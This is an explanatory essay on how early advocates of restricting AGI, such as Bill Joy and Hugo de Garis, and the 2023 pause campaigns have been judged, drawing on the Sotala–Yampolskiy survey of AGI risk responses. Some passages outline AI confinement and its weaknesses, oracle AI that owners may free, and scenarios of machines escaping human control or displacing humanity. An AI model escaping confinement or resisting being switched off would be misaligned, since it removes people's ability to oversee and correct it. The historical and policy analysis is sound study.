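# How early advocates of restricting AGI have been judged since the 2023 pause campaigns

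## Who wanted to restrict AGI before 2015, and what changed in 2023?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Before 2015, a handful of writers and researchers argued that humanity should not build such systems, should build them more slowly, or should at least confine them. Most people in technology thought this impractical, as did most people who worried about AI. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and the first protest group formed within about two months. By August 2026, campaigners for a pause were citing AI builders' own appeals to governments to slow the race, as in WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026).

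People have proposed very different kinds of restriction. Relinquishment is the programmer Bill Joy's word for giving up the development of a technology, and the pursuit of the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. A prohibition is a legal ban on building AGI or superintelligence, with no fixed end date. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable AI, either for a set time or until developers meet stated safety conditions. Compute limits cap or control the chips and computing power used for AI. Confinement means cutting an AI system off from the outside world, for example by denying it internet access, so that it can do little harm; a person can favor confinement and still want AGI built. Supporters of differential progress, the main alternative to all of these, would speed up safety work relative to dangerous capabilities instead of halting development.

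### The early advocates

Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drew the most attention. In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, he suggested that humanity might have to give up at least some AGI research, along with some work in genetics and nanotechnology. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, wrote about the danger for general readers in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on building artificial brains, is an awkward fit among early advocates of restricting AGI. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast that disagreement over whether to build AGI would end in open warfare. He also suggested that, on a cosmic scale, it might not matter if the machines destroyed humanity.

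Several others are much less well known. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose main concern was genetic engineering, also wanted AGI research stopped. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he had dropped the idea by the end of 2014. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that governments could easily regulate chip factories because they were so few and so expensive. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who introduced the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology, treated AGI as an international security problem. Grant Wilson, a lawyer, proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit dangerous research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern.

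The confinement researchers, mostly academics, focused more on how to contain an AGI than on whether to build one. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote about sealing an AI inside a simulated world, and pointed out that even observing that world lets information leak out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew on computer-security research to define the problem formally as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorization. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, examined the available methods and their weaknesses.

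### The state of opinion in 2014

The fullest specialist assessment of these ideas from the time is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), in which Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals then in circulation and judged each kind. The survey, which *Physica Scripta* published online in December 2014, cites more than 300 works. Both authors had a stake in the subject, since Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that did research on safe AGI, and Yampolskiy was reviewing some of his own proposals. But they took the danger seriously and were willing to consider bans, so their rejection of bans is more telling than a skeptic's would have been.

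Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the field into three kinds of approach. The first is action by society, which ranges from ignoring the problem to outlawing AGI. The second is external constraints, which people impose on an AGI from outside. The third is internal design, which means building the system so that its own goals and motives make it safe, or at least easier to control. They held all three to a demanding standard. A full solution has to ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or else stop the unsafe ones from doing serious harm.

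| Family | Proposal | Verdict of Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Action by society | Do nothing | Unreasonable without great confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that human extinction would not matter |
| | Integrate AGIs into law and the economy | Needs a gradual transition, and safe AGIs to enforce the rules |
| | Regulate research | Generally in favor; best method unclear |
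| | Enhance human abilities | Copying human minds into computers might help, but probably not enough alone |
| | Relinquish the technology | Not viable |
| External constraints | Confinement | Useful first line of defense; risky to rely on alone |
| | AGIs that police other AGIs | Works only if most of them are already safe |
| Internal design | "Oracle" AI that only answers questions | Useful stepping stone, but owners will be tempted to set it free |
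| | Learning human values | Among the most important lines of work, if it proves feasible |
| | Human-like minds | Some promise; less reliable than value learning |
| | Reward training or artificial evolution alone | Too crude a control over the system's goals |
| | Formal proof of safety | Very hard, perhaps impossible, but worth attempting |
| | An "AGI nanny" that guards against other AGIs | Some promise; unclear whether it can work |
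| | Built-in motivational weaknesses | Worth studying; not enough alone |

The "relinquish technology" entry covers two kinds of proposal, outlawing AGI and restricting hardware. McKibben argued for outlawing AGI by citing technologies that societies had given up in the past. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries had more recently turned away from the pesticide DDT, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and American farmers grow modified crops widely. They added that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who objected that a ban in one country only moves the work to another. Hughes also rejected the renunciation of biological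 weapons as a precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology and AGI research has no clear line between its safe and dangerous parts.

They cited Berglas and Branwen for hardware restrictions, then dismissed relinquishment as a whole in three sentences. They wrote that it has the same problems as regulation but to a greater degree, that no society has ever given up a general, multi-use technology for good, and that they saw no theoretical reason to expect that one could.

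Regulation had serious problems. A single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe. AGI would give its first owner a huge economic and military advantage, so a limit on research might even encourage a rival to hurry. An AGI project would also be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons program. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation anyway, because they saw an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes and because states had managed to regulate many other technologies.

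The survey's case against bans has two weak points. First, Branwen had offered the kind of theoretical reason it described as missing, and its verdict does not address the point about chip factories. Second, its historical argument is much stronger against giving up AGI permanently than against delaying it. The survey also classed temporary bans as regulation, the approach it favored, and included there Wilson's treaty and a proposal by Yampolskiy and a co-author for research review boards that could impose partial or complete bans. A reader could therefore have accepted every verdict in the survey, rejected Joy's position, and still supported a moratorium.

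Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising medium-term approaches were regulation, merging humans with machines, confinement, oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. For the long run they chose value learning, with human-like design as a fallback. They mainly recommended more funding for research into safe AGI. This is close to differential progress, although they noted that nobody knows for certain which kinds of progress to speed up. One can argue that work on AGI is dangerous until researchers know which designs are safe, or that it should start early, while hardware is primitive enough to keep progress slow.

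They did not expect governments to act soon, since mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and his co-author Joel Pitt had suggested that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI clear to the public and politicians. Goertzel and Pitt added that human-level AGI might follow soon afterwards, while arms-control treaties take years to negotiate.

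### The pause letter of March 2023

GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, came close to being that Sputnik. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. The institute is a nonprofit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

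The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, liability rules, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

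The letter asked for far less than McKibben or Berglas had wanted. It excluded a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay there. On the 2014 map, the request belongs under regulation, next to Wilson's treaty. The precedent the institute chose was also a temporary halt. Scientists had stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on rules for resuming the work safely. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation in a training run.

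Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Two days later the institute reported more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. It also admitted that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early, and that some genuine signatories did not agree with all of it. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

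No pause followed, and some of the people who had asked for one had not expected one. Musk told a conference in France that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and said he had wanted to put his opinion on record. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported the remark along with objections to a pause. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said nobody could plausibly implement a pause and thought the debate about extinction was a waste of time.

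Hinton's objection was the one Hughes had raised against relinquishment more than twenty years earlier. It is weaker against a short pause than against a permanent ban, as the institute argued when it said that six months would not be long enough for anyone to catch up. But the institute also conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, so the objection would have applied again as soon as anyone proposed extending the pause.

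In a September interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people had been afraid to voice their worries in case others called them Luddite scaremongers, and his main goal was to make the conversation respectable. He had an obvious reason to describe the goal this way after his request for a pause had failed. But his account is plausible, because Pichai had guessed in March that the letter was meant to start a conversation.

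The letter did well by that modest standard. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because GPT-4 was alarming people and politicians independently. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained in the same document that there had been much talk but no new laws.

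### PauseAI and Stop AI

A protest movement also took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and began with a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder. PauseAI wants a halt to frontier AI development until developers can prove it safe and the public has democratic control over it, and it keeps its protests legal. It remains small for a mass movement. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a count of around 1,000 people at the 21 November 2026 rally that PauseAI described as its largest.

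Stop AI broke away from PauseAI in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had wanted PauseAI to take up civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American sister organization, told Goldman that she kicked them out. Members of Stop AI have since been jailed for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes the group's aim as a permanent international ban on AGI, which is more drastic than what PauseAI wants. In a notice for one of its protests, Stop AI supported this demand by citing Yampolskiy, who estimates the risk of extinction at 99.99% and had earlier co-written the survey that found bans unworkable.

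Both groups reject violence. They had to repeat this in April 2026, after a man who had posted on their online forums allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then, Stop AI had removed its two founders.

### Diagnosis, forecast, remedy, feasibility

Hinton shared the fear behind the letter but rejected the pause. He did not contradict himself, because a warning of this kind has four parts, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The diagnosis is that the danger is real, the forecast is how and when it will come, the remedy is what people should do about it, and feasibility is whether they can.

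Critics of the pause letter sometimes failed to separate a warning's forecast from its diagnosis, its proposed remedy and the remedy's political feasibility. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argued for some skepticism about AI fears because earlier predictions of doom had been wrong. One of his examples was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963, with nuclear war in mind, put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Humanity's survival counts only weakly against that forecast, since Russell had given it one chance in four. It is little evidence against his diagnosis, because nuclear weapons could still kill hundreds of millions of people. It also doesn't settle whether disarmament was the right remedy or whether the great powers could ever have agreed to it.

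## How has Bill Joy's call for relinquishment been judged?

Bill Joy was an unlikely person to ask for less technology. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the Java programming language, and in 2000 he was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. His essay came out that April in *Wired*, which had celebrated the digital boom throughout the 1990s.

### The argument of the essay

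Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage that especially troubled him described people gradually handing over decisions to machines, because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In its other scenario, humans stayed in control, but a tiny elite ran the machines and did not need everyone else's labor. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he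 saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

Joy's argument starts from his view that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a microbe, a molecular machine or a robot might multiply and get out of control. Joy knew runaway copying from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it disables machines, but he thought that with these technologies it could do great physical damage.

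Joy thought individuals or small groups could misuse the new technologies because doing so would require only knowledge, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had usually required large facilities. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody made money by publicizing the dangers.

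Joy used the physicists who built the atomic bomb as a precedent. They had begun because Hitler might get one first. When Germany surrendered, some of them thought perhaps the work should stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer argued for carrying on. Joy thought the work continued mostly because of momentum, since the first test was close. The physicists went ahead with the test even though they had once worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. In 1946 the United States asked the United Nations to put nuclear weapons work under international control, but the UN never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that an arms race is very hard to end, so people have to agree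 on limits before it starts.

Joy rejected two alternatives to relinquishment. Some people wanted humanity to spread into space quickly, but Joy asked who would be responsible for those left behind. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the living world, made of molecular machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the living world itself.

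Joy called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He expected verification to be difficult but possible. Because the new technologies were commercial, inspectors would have to examine ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. People would lose some privacy, and companies would need new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

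The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program for years after signing it.

Joy also never listed what he wanted people to give up. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took care. His main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would design a plague. He went on writing software, though he said he might one day feel obliged to stop. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, which could mean anything from a short list of forbidden experiments to whole fields of research. Most of his critics assumed he meant whole fields.

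### What he forecast for machines and for nanotechnology

Joy treated the three technologies as one problem, but he expected different things of them, and events have treated his forecasts very differently.

| Technology | What Joy expected | What he feared | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics and AI | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Machines that displace people, or on which people come to depend; a robot species that copies itself | AI does a good deal of expert intellectual work; no robots that reproduce |
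| Nanotechnology | Molecular "assemblers", able to build almost anything, quite likely by about 2020 | Replicators that destroy the biosphere, through an accident or an attack | No such assemblers |
| Genetic engineering | Already far along | An engineered plague | Gene editing in medical use; no known attack with an engineered plague |

Joy based his forecast for intelligent machines almost entirely on hardware. Until 1999 he had expected progress in chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this would be enough for an intelligent robot. He wrote little about how anyone would program one, which is odd given that he had spent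 his career struggling to make software reliable. That struggle led him to think instead that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a future full of intelligent machines would probably not go as planned.

Joy had no theory of what goals an intelligent machine would pursue. He took the danger of depending on machines from Kaczynski, and the danger of competing with them from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Moravec's version, robots outbid people for matter, energy and space, much as mammals from North America had displaced South American marsupials. Joy also doubted that people who copied their minds into machines, as Kurzweil hoped to, would still be human afterwards. Researchers today worry more about systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, which Joy barely touched on.

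Joy was more specific about nanotechnology. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that it might never work, but Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics changed his mind about that too, so both of his forecasts rested on the same report. He now feared what nanotechnologists called "gray goo", a mass of self-replicating assemblers that could reduce the biosphere to dust within days and might come from a simple laboratory accident. The assemblers were never built, and computers improved by means other than molecular electronics, so Joy's date for intelligent machines has held up much better than his reasons for it.

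### The replies of 2000 and 2001

Some early readers doubted that the machines Joy feared would ever work. The Register (2000) thought Joy was right to draw attention to the dangers but questioned whether a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all". It cited the relative failure of artificial intelligence and suggested that a principle like Heisenberg's might one day set a provable limit.

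Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. He agreed with Joy about the dangers, and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He disagreed about how broad relinquishment should be, which he called its "granularity". He argued that nobody could simply cancel nanotechnology, because it was the result of a long trend toward miniaturization in countless projects. If governments banned a broad field, he argued, the work would go underground, and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. Sick people would also lose the treatments that biotechnology promised.

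Kurzweil did accept narrow, or "fine-grained", relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organization, under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to reproduce in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which replicators must get their instructions from a secure central server, so that they cannot multiply on their own. Regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance would provide the remaining protection. As evidence that this could work, he said that computer viruses caused damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks.

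His warning about underground research is convincing for genetic engineering, since a small group could work on a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory. It is much less convincing for the most advanced AI, which developers train on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. Outlaws could copy and adapt existing systems but would struggle to build better ones in secret. A government could build them secretly, but that would be a problem of rivalry between states rather than a black market.

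Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses has a different flaw. People improved their defenses against viruses by suffering infections and recovering from them. Kurzweil expected a far more intense response to replicators that could kill on a large scale, and he was probably right, but a more intense response doesn't help if people can't recover from the first failure. He also offered no narrow rule for AI; his examples of fine-grained relinquishment all concerned nanotechnology.

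The philosopher Max More was much angrier. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of ignoring years of work on these dangers by the Foresight Institute and by More's own circle of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He thought relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical, material and military advantages. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. If only some people gave up the technologies, he argued, they would disarm "the responsible" and leave power with the hateful and the authoritarian. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defenses as they went.

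The record on nuclear weapons is better than More implied. After eight decades, nine countries have them, and many others could have built them but did not. This partial success would not satisfy Joy, who feared a single fatal accident, but it shows that states can forgo a weapon their rivals have.

More's point about disarming the responsible depends on where the danger comes from. Knowing more biology than an enemy helps if the enemy is designing a plague, but if the danger is an AI system that its own developers cannot control, responsible developers who build it first may only make the disaster happen sooner. More ranked runaway AI well above genetic engineering as a threat and wanted more thought about how to limit it. His main answer was that people should merge with the machines gradually, so that the two never became rivals. That requires the merging to keep pace with the machines'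 progress, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

More also objected to relinquishment on moral grounds. Joy's reasoning reminded him of Pascal's wager, in which belief in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More wrote that relinquishment would require a considerable sacrifice, because people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He called death from aging the "serial extinction of humanity". This is a fair challenge to Joy, who said little about how relinquishment might harm the sick. But More valued the free search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits above survival alone. He therefore said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, a disagreement with Joy that evidence about the risks cannot settle.

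In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown, a researcher from Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid (2001) accused technological forecasters of tunnel vision. They argued that forecasters extrapolate from today's technology and forget the laws, markets, protests and institutions that will change its course. In 1940, a physicist predicted household nuclear power and cars that ran on uranium. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100.

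Brown and Duguid used genetically modified crops as an example of the restraints on technology that Joy might have looked for. In the late 1990s the industry had seemed unstoppable, but within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in many countries had forced it to retreat. One company, Aventis CropScience, earned less than $1 million from licensing an engineered corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it did not belong. Brown and Duguid also argued that replicators depend on their surroundings, which people can alter. Computer users, for example, can disconnect from a network or turn off the machine.

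In "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists", John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid were right about nanotechnology but wrong about AI. They pointed out that Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had shown only in simulations that molecular machines were feasible, and that nobody had a detailed plan for getting from there to a practical device. On AI, they described natural language processing as forever just around the corner, and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or learning ability of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference at MIT where experts collectively rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five.

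Brown and Duguid's point about switching machines off does not answer the passage that first worried Joy, in which Kaczynski claimed that people would come to depend on machines too heavily to turn them off. They also made Joy's remedy sound weaker than it was by presenting it as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. They recommended new institutions instead, but Joy had asked for a system of inspecting companies around the world, which would have been a very large new institution.

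Still, they did not want people to ignore him. They observed that a prophet like Joy can prevent the disaster he predicts by warning people about it, and they hoped he would turn out to be wrong for this reason.

### *Wired*'s later descriptions and Joy's later views

*Wired* interviewed Joy in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* in December 2003, after he had left Sun. In the introduction, the magazine called his essay "a Cassandra cry", after the prophetess in Greek myth who told the truth and convinced nobody. It also called the essay "a striking display of ambivalence" and described Joy as still hoping to build a utopia while he worried about an apocalypse. A 2009 update in the magazine recalled "a hair-raising intellectual trip from Kurzweil to Kaczynski". In these passages, *Wired* described Joy's state of mind but did not judge whether he was right, unless one takes the comparison with Cassandra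 literally.

Joy's own tone later softened. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010), who hosts a podcast about the future of technology, recalled a "huge outcry" in which critics called Joy a Luddite and linked him with Kaczynski, although Joy had insisted in his essay that he was no Luddite. In a later TED talk, Joy discussed technologies that inspired him as well as those that worried him. Danaylov summed up the new message as "Proceed with caution" and judged that Joy had become a cautiously optimistic agnostic. Danaylov had tried to interview Joy about the change but could not reach him.

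### Kurzweil and More on the 2023 pause

Kurzweil did not sign the pause letter. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind corporations or nations that did not. He also wrote that AI promised great benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, and he thought people could address the signatories' safety concerns in "a more tailored way".

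Kurzweil's objections to the 2023 pause letter were similar to his objections to Joy in 2000. He again argued that restrictions would sacrifice benefits, and the "tailored" approach he preferred was close to the "fine-grained" relinquishment he had proposed earlier. But in 2000 he had expected a ban to help terrorists working underground, while in 2023 he expected a pause to help ordinary competitors working in the open. The newer argument is a better one against restricting AI, since those competitors exist and can afford large data centers. His complaint that the letter was vague is weaker, because its organizers had suggested a computing threshold.

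A six-month pause on one kind of training run was itself a fairly narrow form of relinquishment. In 2000 Kurzweil had endorsed a rule against self-replicating devices that nobody yet knew how to build, and obeying it required little sacrifice from anyone. The pause would have required an immediate sacrifice from the leading laboratories, including Google, where Kurzweil had worked since 2012. He may have been right to reject the pause, but he did not make clear what restriction on AI would be fine-grained enough for him to accept.

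More's view of the letter itself is harder to establish. By June 2023 he had written an essay about AI as an "existential opportunity", a reversal of the usual "existential risk". The title suggests that he still saw the greater danger in missing the benefits, as he had in 2000. The futurist David Wood answered him in *The rise of AI* (2023). Wood also hoped for a future of abundance, but he wanted people to study where regulation had worked in other industries, where it had gone wrong, and what was unprecedented about advanced AI. More thanked him in a comment and disputed his first point. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate on AI futures between More and three other veterans of the Extropians mailing list, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades.

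### Was Joy right?

The most detailed recent verdict, from the economic commentator James Pethokoukis in the spring of 2024, was hostile. *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* treated Joy's essay as the symbolic moment when America turned from 1990s optimism toward fear of the future. Pethokoukis denied that the essay was prescient, arguing that nanomachines of the kind Joy described remained a cliché of science fiction and that gene editing looked "more promising than scary". In his view, AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future would need people, "at least as workers".

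Pethokoukis then suggested that Joy's essay might have done real harm. The United States began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Supporters had promoted it as a way to pursue Drexler's molecular machines, but it never pursued them, and Pethokoukis thought fears like Joy's were a possible reason. The nanotechnology that did arrive is mostly materials for products such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. To show what the world might have lost, he quoted an estimate by the economist Eli Dourado that if mature nanotechnology had a one percent chance of doubling the world's output, getting it a year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so doubling it for a year would add $100 trillion, and one percent of that is $1 trillion.

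Pethokoukis's two charges are in tension. If Joy frightened governments out of building molecular machines, the lack of such machines doesn't count against his forecast. It would also mean that a society can relinquish a technology without a treaty, by not funding it, which Joy's critics had called impossible. But there is little evidence that Joy had this effect. Pethokoukis said only "possibly", and Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that nobody had a workable route to the machines, which is a simpler explanation for their absence.

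Pethokoukis, though a firm critic of Joy's essay, agreed by 2024 that AI had made its title a reasonable question. Joy had given 2030 as the date for intelligent robots. With four years to go, that date looks far better than the expert opinion that Brown and Duguid cited against him.

Surprisingly few people defend Joy by name, given how many now share his worry. Pethokoukis noted that social media users had recently rediscovered the essay, but he also called it a favorite text of conspiracy theorists. The clearest defense came eight years before the pause letter, in Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us Revisited* (2015). In it, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued that complex systems can be fragile in ways nobody foresees until they fail. He said this was why Joy had seen the three technologies as "interwoven systems expanding over the globe beyond human control". Nader drew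 support from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had told *Science* that disaster might come through corporations seeking an advantage, countries racing their enemies, or a slow slide into dependence. The last of these is close to the Kaczynski passage that had disturbed Joy.

Bill McKibben still opposed AGI when the letter began to circulate. His *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* called for "trying to shut down this technology before it does deep damage". It argued that human beings are already good enough to solve their problems, if more slowly, and that their limits are part of what makes them human. Joy had ended his essay similarly, quoting Thoreau on being rich in the things one can afford to let alone. This part of Joy's case does not depend on any forecast, but it is the part that Kurzweil's point about the sick challenges most directly, because people who are dying of cancer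 do not think medicine is already good enough.

Joy himself does not appear to have taken part in the recent debate. Pethokoukis quoted only his words from 2000, and Kurzweil did not mention him when explaining in 2023 why he refused to sign the letter. It is unclear whether Joy signed it, and searches for his later views found nothing more recent than the 2003 interview and the TED talk.

### Which parts of the warning have held up?

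Joy's warning about the dangers of new technology was never as controversial as his reputation suggests. Kurzweil accepted the dangers in 2000, and More, though scornful, agreed that runaway AI was one of them. Brown and Duguid thought the threats were real but doubted that they could end humanity. Joy was much less successful at explaining how AI would become dangerous. He centered his case on self-replication, but AI became alarming without robots that build other robots.

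Joy also wrongly predicted that the new technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials. The most capable AI systems require huge data centers and chips that very few factories can make. Small groups can still do harm with a finished system, since someone who obtains a trained model can copy it like any other file, but they cannot easily produce the next, more powerful one.

Relinquishment has lost support even among people who want AI restricted. Few campaigners now propose giving up whole fields of knowledge. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute promised readers a long "AI summer" enjoying the systems they already had. The letter shared one argument with Joy's essay, that society had held back from other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again.

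Joy's own premises made his proposal less feasible. If dangerous work requires only knowledge, inspectors can only inspect what people know and write to each other, so Joy expected a large loss of privacy and More could predict authoritarian control. Joy recognized that nuclear weapons had been easier to monitor, because instruments can detect radioactivity and atomic tests. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case than he expected, since inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data center uses. This doesn't make governments more willing to agree, which was More's objection in 2000 and Kurzweil's in 2023. But if they agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, they could check on one another with far less intrusion than Joy thought necessary.

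## What became of Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over AGI?

Hugo de Garis raised Joy's question eleven years before Joy did. In his *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that twenty-first-century politics would revolve around who or what should be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on the subject. By the time he published *The Artilect War* in 2005, he expected the argument to end in the deadliest war in history.

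### Artilects, Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence, far beyond AGI, which only has to match people. He justified the idea with arithmetic about hardware. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits a second in all. *The Artilect War*, a paper from around 2008 that condensed the book, compared the brain with a hand-held computer that stores one bit on every atom. Such a device could process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. An asteroid-sized machine could process 10⁵².

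These figures measure processing speed, and some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough hardware would produce a mind. He replied in an online version of *The Artilect War* (2001) that nature assembles an intelligent brain out of molecules whenever a baby develops, so scientists would eventually learn to do it too. This argument shows at most that a machine could be as intelligent as a person. It gives no reason to think that a machine a trillion trillion times faster would be smarter by a similar factor.

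De Garis thought humanity would split into three camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, which they see as the destiny of the species and almost as a religion. "Terrans", named after the Latin for earth, want to stop them. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Terrans regard an advanced Cyborg as just as alien as an artilect, so they count Cyborgs as enemies too.

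The Terran case is the best part of his argument. An artilect might care as little about people as people care about a mosquito. It might be grateful to its makers, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, especially if engineers had produced it by artificial evolution, which makes designs too complex to predict. The only way to eliminate the risk is never to build one. Cosmists who build one anyway risk the lives of everyone who objected.

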